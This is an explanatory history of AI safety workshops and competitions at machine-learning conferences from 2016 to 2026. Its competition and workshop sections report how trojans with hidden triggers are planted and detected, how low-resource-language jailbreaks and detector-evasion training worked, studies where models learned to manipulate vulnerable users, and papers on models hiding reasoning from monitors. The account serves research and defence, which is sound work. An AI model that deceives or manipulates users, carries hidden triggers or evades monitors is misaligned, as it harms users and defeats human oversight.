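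The calculation does not show whether paying for analyses of existential risk was a good idea. The model assumes that more prize money attracts more entrants, and that every entrant's research shifts by the same amount regardless of the size of the prizes. CAIS did not compare the $50,000 for analyses with the $50,000 for best papers. Cutting the prize for analyses would do more damage than the table indicates if writing them changed people's minds, and less if entrants didn't mean what they wrote.

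The two comparisons with direct funding favor the events. CAIS assumed that the funded scientist was 10 times as able as the average researcher and worked on a subject 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes 100 QARYs for the year, or 84 after adjustments. But it also assumed that the benefit ended with the grant, while someone who watched a talk at the workshop would keep a slightly different research interest for decades. A year of full-time work on trojans would probably influence a person's later research at least as much as an afternoon online.

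### Whose judgement?

Most of the important inputs were opinions. CAIS asked people with experience of the programmes what they thought participants had worked on before and afterwards, and combined the answers with its own ratings of each subject's relevance. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and that future assessments should compare participants' research records with those of a control group. It also warned that two plausible views about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold. A hypothetical contest on stopping AI systems from seeking power scored 9,900, about 25 times as much as the trojan contest, largely because CAIS considered its topic 10 times as relevant.

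CAIS lists both the workshop and the trojan contest among its past projects, so it was rating its own work. To its credit, it published the code and described the results as a starting point that should support decisions rather than determine them.

One reader went through the code for the social and found that the average relevance of an attendee's research rose from 0.206 to 0.257. This 25% increase seemed large for one social event, especially as CAIS had counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The reader also worked out that each attendee was supposed to produce about half a QARY. That figure follows from multiplying the 0.05 shift by an average weight of 2.2 scientists per attendee and by a little over four years (60 years reduced fourteenfold), so any doubt has to be about the 0.05.

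The assumed rise of 0.05 seems less extravagant when expressed in people. It would result if one participant in 200 gave up irrelevant work for a whole career on something CAIS rated at 10. For the workshop's 550 or so participants, that is about three people. The assumption is so hard to check partly because even a careful survey could miss three such people, or credit the workshop with three who were about to change subject anyway.

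Another reader asked where these conversion estimates came from. CAIS explained its interviews, conceded that they were a "far from a perfect" process, and argued that the ranking did not depend much on it. The assumed shifts differed between programmes by a factor of only about 2, while costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average weight of a participant by about 7. The reader was not persuaded, because the small difference in shifts was itself a guess. If workshops converted 100 times as many people as socials, the order would change.

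A much smaller error would erase the social's lead over the workshop. That lead is about ninefold, so the two would be equal if CAIS had underestimated by a factor of nine how much a day of talks and papers affects a participant, relative to a meet-up.

CAIS's model is also a limited measure of whether the workshop connected two communities, because CAIS counted a benefit only when researchers moved towards subjects it already valued. If Sadigh or Bo Li had persuaded a safety researcher to drop a bad idea, the model would have recorded a gain only if CAIS also thought the idea was bad.

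## 2017–2026: safety competitions at NeurIPS

Unlike a workshop, a competition has one fixed task, secret test data, a common score and a public ranking. Entrants do not need an opinion about advanced AI or a supervisor who cares about safety. A student who likes winning contests, or a company that wants to show off its engineers, has enough reason to work on the problem for a few months.

Secret test data stop entrants from adjusting a method until it happens to do well on the examples they have. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains a further difficulty in research on attacks, which is that a new defence may survive testing only because the researcher did not attack it hard enough. In a competition, the attacks come from independent teams who are also trying to win.

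### Attacks and defences, 2017–2018

NIPS opened a competition track in 2017 and chose five contests from 23 proposals, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017). Google Brain ran one on adversarial examples and offered no prize money. The organizers called robustness to adversarial examples an important part of AI safety, and one organizer, Ian Goodfellow, made a similar case at that year's alignment workshop.

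Teams could enter a program that altered images to make classifiers mislabel them, a program that forced a particular wrong label, or a classifier that resisted both. The limit on changes to each pixel ranged from 4 to 16 steps on a 255-step scale, and attackers could not query the classifiers they were attacking. The organizers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images. A defence's score was the share of altered images it still labelled correctly, averaged over all the attacks.

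The final round had 91 general attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The top teams included people from Snap, Sony Mobile and Microsoft, but a group from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its defence scored 95.3%, compared with 77.3% for the best defence supplied by the organizers. But the winning defence labelled only 11.8% of images correctly against the attack that worked best on it. The defence with the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th.

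The ranking was therefore a poor measure of security, because a real attacker will use whichever attack works. The organizers also published the worst-case figures, so readers can see the problem.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* describes a 2018 successor that made the test harder by letting attackers query each model and tailor their attacks to it. The organizers, from Google Brain and three universities, offered $15,000 in cloud computing credits (AIcrowd's *nips 2018 adversarial vision challenge untargeted attack track* (2018)).

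### Minecraft tasks without a reward

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 dealt with specification, the part of safety that had attracted few papers at the 2019 workshop. Entrants built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals, and building a house that suited its village without damaging it. The organizers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function, because it is hard to write a program that recognizes a scenic waterfall. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better agent, and a rating system designed for games turned their choices into scores.

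The organizers hoped that teams would train agents on human feedback, but allowed any method. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 300 registered participants and ten teams that attempted all four tasks. None of the top teams used live human feedback during training. The winner, KAIROS, combined movement learned from the recordings with hand-written rules. The third-placed team trained a preference model, but ran out of time to collect preferences from people and generated them automatically. The model predicted these preferences correctly more than 80% of the time, but the agent did not visibly improve, so the team left the model out.

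BASALT received 271 submissions, while a sister contest whose tasks did have a reward received 1,190. Shah and colleagues suspect that entrants were put off partly because they could not easily check whether a change had helped. This difficulty limits safety competitions in general, since they work best when progress is easy to measure.

Participation grew in 2022 to 63 teams and 504 submissions, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The top three teams won $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. The winner averaged 0.73 on the judges' scale, compared with −0.32 for the organizers' agent and 2.17 and 2.43 for two human players. The winning team trained networks to recognize caves and animals but used a fixed script to build houses. KAIROS returned with a method that learned from human preferences, as the organizers had wanted, and came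 ninth, slightly below the organizers' agent. One of the contest's advisers gave it a $1,000 research prize. The contest reached well beyond safety research, since KAIROS included researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and other co-authors of the report worked at the Chinese games company NetEase.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022

An attacker who plants a trojan, or hidden fault, in a network also chooses the trigger that sets it off. For example, a network may read traffic signs correctly unless a sign has a particular small patch, in which case it reports whatever the attacker chose. Ordinary tests will not reveal the trojan because ordinary signs do not have the patch. This matters to anyone who downloads a network trained by a stranger.

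The organizers, who included Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, also gave a longer-term reason for the contest on its website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022). They called trojans the closest modern analogue of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the $50,000 in prizes. The organizers planned for over 6,000 networks and eventually trained 8,000, according to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). All were small image classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs or everyday objects. To make the trojans hard to find, the organizers started from clean networks and kept the altered versions as similar to the originals as possible.

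In the main track, entrants received 1,000 networks, each labeled as clean or containing a trojan, and had to give each network in a secret test set a suspicion score. The organizers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trojan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. If two networks with trojans score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the network with the trojan scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%.

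In other tracks, entrants had to predict which wrong label a trojan produced, locate the patch, or plant trojans that existing detectors would miss. In a final round, entrants tried to detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the evasion track.

| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% | $10,000 |
| Predicting the label | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% | $5,000 |
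| Locating the patch | overlap with the real patch | 6.6% | 28.4% | $5,000 |
| Evading detectors (lower is better) | highest AUROC of three detectors | 73.9% | 49.3% | $5,000 |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% | $3,000 |

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries. Each track had far fewer teams, and *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts at most 18 in the detection task. Many entrants were engineers, which is one reason CAIS later rated the contest's value per dollar well below the ML Safety Workshop's. The winning detection team came from Exness, an online trading company, and a safety workshop would probably not have reached them.

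For most of the networks, the Exness team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's parameters and trained a simple model to recognize trojans from them. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, since even a small network has a huge number of parameters where a trojan could be hidden. They concluded that a trojan that fools every existing detector may still be easy for a new one to detect. The final round supports this conclusion, because the established detectors did little better than chance on its trojans, while two teams detected them perfectly.

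But the defenders could design detectors after the method of hiding was fixed, and the attackers could not respond. The main track also gave entrants a thousand labelled example networks that the organizers had made in the same way as the test networks. Someone checking a downloaded network has no such examples from its attacker, so a detector that learned the traces of one procedure might miss those of another. Most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network, which also suggests some tuning to the dataset.

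The analogy with a treacherous turn has the same weakness, because nobody has a thousand advanced AI systems labelled "honest" or "deceptive" to train a detector on.

Entrants were much worse at locating the patch than at detecting that there was one. An overlap score of 28.4% means that a predicted patch the same size as the real one covers about 44% of it. For evasion, the organizers rewarded low AUROC without limit, but a detector with an AUROC of 30% is still useful, because anyone who reverses its answers gets 70%. Some entrants exploited this scoring rule on two of the three detectors. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winners beat the baseline even after accounting for this, and that they reduced the strongest detector to chance.

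### Language models, 2023

The next edition moved to language models, with a $30,000 prize pool (CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023)). The organizers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two models, ten for each of 100 harmful computer commands. Each trojan made the model answer a particular innocent-looking phrase, called a trigger, with one of the commands. Entrants saw all the commands and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

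A team's score was the average of how reliably its proposed triggers produced the commands and how closely they resembled the real triggers (recall). Top teams scored nearly 100% on reliability. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no team exceeded 17% on recall. Random phrases score about 14% because they share some words with the real triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three standard methods that scored lower than random phrases.

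A team that produced every command but matched the triggers no better than chance would therefore have scored (100 + 14) / 2 = 57%, and no team could have scored above 58.5%. The leaderboard ranked teams on producing the commands, which the best teams could do almost perfectly, although no team had made progress on finding the triggers, the task named in the contest's title.

Straznickas and colleagues explain that searching did not help because a model with trojans also produces the planted commands in response to many phrases other than the real triggers. When they started a search from a real trigger in the smaller model, small changes led to a more effective phrase about two times in three. A search for the most effective phrase will therefore usually move away from the real trigger even if it starts there. Starting from the trigger for one command also often made it much quicker to find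 a phrase that produced another command. They suspected that the trojans had become connected inside the model, but did not find out how.

They expect the problem to be harder outside a contest, where a defender would not have the list of commands, any known triggers or a copy of the original model. However, they point out that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the triggers, and the 2023 contest did not test detection. Detectors for language models have since fallen well short of the near-perfect results on image classifiers in 2022. In an October 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government programme, their AUROCs were below 60%, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

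The 2023 contest also had a red-teaming track, in which entrants wrote programs to get harmful answers from a model that Meta had trained to refuse. Software judged the answers at first, but the organizers re-scored the top ten teams by hand, according to Mazeika's *TDC 2023 Update* (2023). Straznickas and colleagues sometimes saw the model agree to a harmful request, begin to answer and then refuse halfway through. They also warned that some published comparisons of attacks were misleading because researchers had chosen models that were easy to attack or set up rival methods badly, problems that a shared contest can expose.

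### Agents and cooperation, 2024–2026

At NeurIPS 2024, the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety continued the search for triggers in models that write software. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants received five examples and had to recover tens of secret triggers, each at most ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The scoring used the same two measures as in 2023.

The Concordia Contest, held the same year, tested whether an agent could cooperate. Each team designed one agent, built on a language model, for five kinds of social situation, including haggling, organizing a labour dispute and agreeing on which pub to visit. Success depended on skills such as keeping promises and finding compromises. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, though only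 25 teams entered a final agent. A language model helped score the outcomes, which is much cheaper than collecting the roughly 3,000 human judgements that BASALT needed in 2022. But an agent can score well by producing outcomes that the model rates highly, even if they aren't good, and BASALT used human judges to avoid this kind of problem.

NeurIPS has since put more weight on the lasting contributions of its competitions. In its 2026 guidelines, it tells reviewers to look for "scientific insight and lasting community resources, not just a leaderboard" (NeurIPS, 2026). Organizers of 2025 competitions could submit their analyses to the 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track. Each competition at the 2026 conference is due to have its own in-person workshop.

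### What researchers reused

There is clearer evidence of researchers reusing the contests' tasks and data than the winning entries. The 2017 contest is a partial exception. Its winners published their defence as a separate paper, and within months *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) used the top three defences, with three of the organizers' models, to test a new attack. The new attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest.

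BASALT's recordings and human judgements became *BEDD* (2023), a dataset for training and testing agents on tasks that are hard to specify. The 2022 trojan networks are still available to download. The European Space Agency's later contest on trojans in forecasting models adopted the 2023 edition's problem of identifying triggers.

The red-teaming data from 2023 probably had the most influence. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), researchers extended the data and rereleased it as part of *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on chatbots and of how well chatbots refuse harmful requests. *MLRC-Bench* reused the 2024 trigger task to test whether AI agents can do machine learning research.

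## 2023–2026: the spread of language-model safety workshops

Before chatbots, a researcher who wanted to study a misaligned system usually had to build one. Teams at the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop used grid worlds, mazes and altered video games, and a sceptic could object that nobody would ever use such agents. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could test a product that millions of people used. Researchers only had to type a request and read the answer, and a harmful answer was an immediate problem for the company.

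Chatbots also combined several research subjects in one system. Companies trained them on human ratings, a method that alignment researchers had helped develop. The same model might reveal a phone number from its training data, repeat a stereotype about women, or explain how to make a bomb. Specialists in privacy, fairness and computer security were studying the same few models as alignment researchers. From 2023, these groups organized workshops on the models, sometimes together.

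The right-hand column below mixes different kinds of figure, depending on what the organizers published.

| Workshop | Where and when | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research | NeurIPS, 16 December 2023 and 14 December 2024 | – |
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | ICLR, 11 May 2024 | – |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML, 26 July 2024 | 76 contributions |
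| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS, 15 December 2024 | – |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS, December 2024; ICML, 11 July 2026 | – |
| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR, 28 April 2025 | over 100 submissions |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML, 19 July 2025 and 10 July 2026 | 225 at the 2025 evening social |
| Agents in the Wild | ICLR, 26 April 2026; ICML, 11 July 2026; NeurIPS, scheduled for December 2026 | 235 submissions and over 800 expected attendees at the first |

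The governance figure comes from an invitation to drinks, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025). No workshop in the table has figures for both submissions and acceptances, so their selectivity can't be compared. Agents in the Wild received 235 submissions, more than twice the average expected for ICLR workshops in 2025. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, reports that organizers of the 40 workshops expected 3,685 submissions in total, or about 92 each.

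### Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research

This workshop, known as SoLaR, first met in New Orleans. Its twelve organizers included David Krueger, who had helped run the 2017 alignment workshop, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies bias in language technology. In talks at the workshop, Deborah Raji discussed how to measure real-world harms, and the economist Anton Korinek discussed economic disruption. Andy Zou presented universal jailbreaks, which work on many models. Owain Evans, who had also taken part in the 2017 workshop, asked whether models can reason without writing out their steps.

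*Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (NeurIPS, 2023) puts safety last in a list of things to promote, after fairness, equity, accountability and transparency, and does not define safety separately.

The best paper, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, showed why these subjects belonged together. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave usable help in at least one of several languages, which is a sensible measure because an attacker can try them all. Zulu alone worked about 53% of the time, and the original English less than 1%.

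Companies had collected little safety training data in these languages. Yong and colleagues pointed out that this neglect had once mainly hurt their speakers, but now put every user at risk because anyone could use a translation service. The result was relevant to both fairness and security research.

Charlotte Nicks and colleagues trained a small language model to evade software meant to detect machine-written text, using the detector's own "human-ness" score as the reward. In less than a day, the AUROC of one OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When they let perplexity rise to 9.9, the AUROC fell to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. The model also evaded detectors it had not been trained against. They advised people to stop relying on such tools. The attack used the mechanism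 that Goodfellow had described to the alignment workshop in 2017.

For the second edition, in Vancouver, the organizers said they wanted the AI safety community to talk to researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) also announces a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing ever more capable and general models. It lists the panellists as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had become an advocate for safety, Margaret Mitchell, known for her work on AI ethics, and Jeff Clune. Few earlier safety workshops had included the case for stopping in their programmes.

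One of the contributed talks that year was on manipulation. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Spot checks would often miss this, because a random sample of 20 conversations would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including no vulnerable user.

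The third edition of SoLaR moved to COLM, a newer conference on language models, in October 2025. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) lists "safety, robustness, and alignment" as one of nine technical topics. Philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers had a separate track with separate reviewers. This kept philosophers' papers away from reviewers who expected experiments, but it also meant that the two groups could take part in the same workshop without having to meet each other's standards.

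### Next Generation of AI Safety

A workshop at ICML 2024 in Vienna treated safety as closer to product quality. In the call for papers, ICML (2024), the organizers asked for new techniques for generating training data, moderating content and training models, and noted "trade-offs between safety objectives and operational efficiency". A typical problem would be a filter that catches more harmful answers but doubles the waiting time. They planned four invited talks, two sessions of contributed talks and two hours of posters.

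ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* workshop lists 76 contributions and their authors, who include the alignment researchers Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan and the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Between them, four of the nine organizers were authors on four of the contributions. NeurIPS's current rules would forbid this.

Two of those organizers had worked with Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI on rule-based rewards. A company that relies on human ratings must collect new ones whenever its safety policy changes. Mu and colleagues instead wrote the policy as short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a brief apology" or "judges the user". A language model checks each statement, and the results adjust the usual reward:

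total reward = usual reward + w₁ × rule₁ + w₂ × rule₂ + …

Suppose the usual reward gives 2 points to an answer with bomb-making instructions and 1 point to a short refusal. If the rules subtract 3 points for the instructions and add 1 for a polite refusal, the instructions total −1 and the refusal totals 2, so training favours the refusal.

Mu and colleagues judged the result with an F1 score that combined safety (avoiding unsafe answers) and usefulness (not refusing harmless requests). A chatbot that refused everything would get 100% on safety, 0% on usefulness and an F1 of zero. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings. It suits rules that another model can check by reading the answer, so it offers little protection against a system that writes acceptable answers for bad reasons.

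Tom Tseng and colleagues presented a study of defences for programs that play the board game Go. Earlier research had shown that a simple trick could beat Go programs that easily defeat the best human players. Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training the program on positions that use the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but all three lost to attackers trained against them. There is little reason to expect chatbots to be easier to defend, since they have to deal with anything a person might type, while Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

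### Narrower subjects

Other organizers chose narrower topics or defined the scope of their workshops differently. The organizers of the 2024 workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models (SeT LLM) invited work on attacks, hidden faults and privacy, as well as copyright and plagiarism detection. A paper could fit this workshop without being about physical or social danger.

The website of the Safe Generative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024 opens with the statement that many researchers believe AI could endanger society, especially if it becomes smarter than people. It then lists seven familiar concerns, such as biased content, privacy and overconfidence, none of which is specific to AI smarter than people. Two years earlier, the organizers of the ML Safety Workshop had left extinction out of their description in the conference programme. By 2024 a workshop on ordinary machine learning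 problems could open its description with a danger to society, though this had little visible effect on which papers the organizers requested.

Two workshops questioned what alignment should mean. Pluralistic Alignment dealt with conflicts between people's preferences. For example, if 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a chatbot trained to win the most approval will always be blunt. According to ICML, the organizers of the second edition proposed to borrow from the ways that societies govern themselves and reach consensus. ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) objected that researchers treated alignment as a one-way process in which the machine adapts to people. It argued that people change as well, so a system that suits its users today may not suit the habits they form by using it. The organizers also wanted to bring in specialists in human-computer interaction,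 whom they thought alignment workshops had neglected.

The Technical AI Governance workshop was about tools for enforcing rules. The think tank interface, where co-organizer Lisa Soder worked, explained that regulators and companies often have policies but no technical means of carrying them out. For instance, a law may require outside audits when no one knows how to give an auditor enough access to a model while keeping the model secret.

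The second edition included six papers from MIRI, which had helped organize the first reliability workshop in 2016. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one on how states may lose the option of governing AI if they wait too long. Another discusses and suggests countermeasures to developers spreading training over many sites, which makes it harder to control AI by restricting computer chips. The reliability workshop's organizers had kept even value learning out of their 2016 abstract, so accepting these papers is a considerable change for an ICML workshop.

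### Counting titles

Counting relevant titles in the official lists of accepted workshops gives a rough measure of how far the subject had spread. The simplest count includes only titles with the word "safety". A wider count adds "alignment", "trustworthy", "security", "interpretability" and "governance", and a looser version also accepts related words such as "safe", "aligned", "trust" and "interpretable". The 2024 titles come from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024).

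| List | Titles | "Safety" | Wider rule | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 0 | 3 (5%) | 6 (11%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 0 | 2 (5%) | 3 (8%) |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 2 (5%) | 9 (20%) | 9 (20%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 2 (2%) | 10 (10%) | 15 (15%) |

Safety accounts for about 2% to 14% of the NeurIPS 2026 workshops, depending on how safety workshops are counted. The two workshops with "safety" in their titles have little in common, since one is about AI agents and the other is about protecting children.

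Each rule also matches some titles it shouldn't. "Governance" matches a workshop on how to run academic conferences, and "trustworthy" matches one on generating long videos. At ICLR 2025, one of the two workshops in the wider count is on representational alignment, which compares how brains and machines encode information and doesn't necessarily involve anyone's goals.

The word "safety" appears in eight of the 44 ICML abstracts, though one mentions only "public safety". Another workshop has the word only in its title, which brings the total to nine, the same as under the wider rule, but only six workshops are on both lists. The title rule leaves out a workshop on "epistemic intelligence", whose organizers ask for papers on AI safety and alignment, and the search for "safety" leaves out the workshop on technical governance.

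The number of safety workshops at NeurIPS has almost certainly risen, but workshop titles are poor evidence that their share of the programme has. Under the looser version, the count went from six in 2024 to 15 in 2026, an increase of 150%. The whole programme grew by 82% over the same period, partly because the conference now meets in three cities, so the share rose by only about 37%. Even that rise may reflect a change in the words used in titles. The 2024 list included SoLaR and workshops called "Red Teaming GenAI", "New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning", "Regulatable ML" and "Evaluating Evaluations", none of which matches any of the rules. Adding these five would bring 2024 to 11 of 56, or 20%, which is more than the 2026 figure. The 2026 count also needs correcting, by adding a few workshops, such as "Who Verifies the Agents?", and removing the one on running conferences.

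### The crowd of agents

The growth in workshops on agents is much easier to see. Two of the 56 NeurIPS workshop titles in 2024 contained "agent" or "agentic", compared with 23 of 102 in 2026. At ICML in 2026, eight of 44 titles did, after the chairs had rejected most proposals on agents. ICML received at least 60 proposals on agentic AI, so it can have accepted at most 13% of them, while it accepted at least 19% of the others. Neu and Paquette add that many of the agent proposals had similar goals and even the same invited speakers.

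Agents change the safety problem because they act. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent has already deleted files or sent money, it may be too late to correct the mistake. This was the main theme of the Agents in the Wild workshop in Rio de Janeiro. ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* calls the meeting the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of deployed agents, but this claim is doubtful because NeurIPS hosted a workshop called "Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents" in 2024. Dawn Song, an organizer of the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, helped organize the Rio meeting, and Bo Li, a panellist in 2022, was also on the Rio panel, according to ICLR's *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026).

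The series grew quickly. ICML accepted the second edition on 1 April, and its organizers published the call for papers on 10 April, before the first had taken place. The dates in Agents in the Wild (2026) show that papers were due on 1 May, five days after the meeting in Rio, so authors had little time to learn from the first workshop before submitting to the second. The series meets three times in eight months, which leaves researchers little time to do new work between meetings.

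The call for papers lists twelve topics. Safety and alignment come first, followed by broad subjects such as benchmarks, post-training, and "agent systems and infrastructure", so someone could reasonably submit a paper on making agents run faster. This breadth probably helps explain the 235 submissions and makes that number a weak measure of interest in safety.

On the same day in Rio, another group held ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), a workshop on hallucinations (confident false statements) and whether people can rely on agents to do delegated tasks correctly. An agent that invents a bank account number does the same damage as one that an attacker tricks into using the wrong account, so the audiences for the two meetings must have overlapped, but nobody could attend all of both.

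Safety remained a minor topic at agent workshops. Of the 23 accepted for NeurIPS 2026, only Agents in the Wild meets the wider rule, and the looser version adds two, one on interpreting agents' behaviour and one on health care. The others have titles about enterprise tasks, biology, operating systems and agents that manage other agents. Some of their organizers will certainly discuss safety, but researchers who want to make agents more capable have many more places to meet than those who want to control agents.

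### One subject or several

The spread of safety workshops looks most like acceptance by the wider field when the people choosing the workshops had no stake in safety. ICML's two chairs picked Technical AI Governance and Pluralistic Alignment over about 200 other proposals, and ICLR (2026) listed alignment among the main subjects of its workshops.

Workshop labels still varied widely, and "trustworthy" had become the broadest. ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists 144 accepted papers. They include two on central questions in alignment: whether monitors can detect sabotage by an AI system, and whether models can hide their thoughts from a monitor. Others deal with traffic forecasts and clinical risk scores. "Safety" appears in the workshop's subtitle but in only 14 paper titles, and the two papers on monitors are not among them. An alignment researcher might well find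 an audience there among people who came for medical statistics, though it is unclear whether the two groups talked to each other.

Timetables are better evidence of fragmentation than names. Every ICML workshop in 2026 ran from eight to five on one of two days. Of the nine that meet the wider rule, four were on 10 July and five on 11 July, so nobody could attend more than two in full. ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) describes an attempt to bring safety researchers together with people working on governance and on AI for social good. Its organizers recruited 237 reviewers. The workshop ran at the same time as Technical AI Governance and the workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

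NeurIPS has scheduled safety workshops in three cities this December. Those in Sydney, on 11 and 12 December, cover trustworthy evaluation, alignment between people and AI systems that change together, firmer scientific foundations for interpretability, and the verification of agents. Sydney will also host *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, whose organizers now describe the risks as "no longer hypothetical". On 12 and 13 December, Paris will host a workshop on the security of language models and another edition of Trustworthy AI for Good, while Atlanta will host workshops on child safety and on whether language models can be trusted to grade one another. The split may separate researchers who could easily have met at a single workshop in 2023, such as those who attack language models and those who build defences for agents.

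## 2016–2026: interpretability workshops

Interpretability researchers try to make machine learning models understandable to people, and they have run workshops at ICML and NeurIPS since 2016. The early organizers mostly wanted to explain a prediction to the person who had to act on it, such as a doctor. The largest recent workshops are for people who want to work out how a network computes its answers. Many of these people took up the subject because they were worried about advanced AI.

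### Explanations for doctors

Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney held the first workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. According to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), the invited speakers included the economist Susan Athey, Rich Caruana of Microsoft, and Percy Liang, who helped organize the reliability workshop the same week. Adrian Weller, who also helped organize the reliability workshop, became an editor of the series in 2017 (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017). He was still helping to run the workshop at its fifth edition in 2020.

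Kim also helped organize a workshop at NIPS 2016 in Barcelona, which emphasized learning about the world from a model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, Wilson, Kim and Herlands give the example of a model that predicts crime well. If people could understand its structure, they might learn what drives crime and write better policy. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee gave one of the best-paper talks there, on a hidden unity among explanation methods (NeurIPS, *Best paper award talks*, 2016). Their approach, later called SHAP, divides a prediction among a model's inputs much as game theorists divide a joint profit among partners. It became one of the most widely used explanation tools.

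*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the standard argument for interpretability work. It describes a neural network from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The network was the team's most accurate model. A less accurate model, made of readable rules and trained on the same records, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatics went to hospital quickly and doctors treated them aggressively. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern but could not check, so they decided not to use it.

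Caruana and colleagues later returned to these records with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

Suppose everything except asthma adds up to −2.2 for one patient, a predicted risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.7, the total is −2.9 and the predicted risk falls to 5%. A doctor can see the −0.7, recognize that it is dangerous for this purpose, and change it to +0.7, which raises the predicted risk to 18%. The real model was as accurate as the old network. It also showed that chest pain and heart disease seemed to protect patients, which the readable rules had not revealed. Caruana says that whether the model is right depends on what people use it for. An insurer forecasting its costs, for example, would want to keep the −0.7.

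### Is interpretability necessary?

On 7 December 2017, four researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at a NIPS symposium in Long Beach. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it does not. LeCun argued that testing is what matters, since people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana thought that some flaws in the testing can be found only when someone can interpret the model.

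The pneumonia case supports Caruana's position. The test records came from hospitals that had treated asthmatics urgently, so a model that rated them low-risk would pass. Testing alone could have exposed the mistake only if doctors had withheld that treatment and counted the deaths. LeCun's position is stronger where mistakes do little harm and new data are plentiful, as in a board game.

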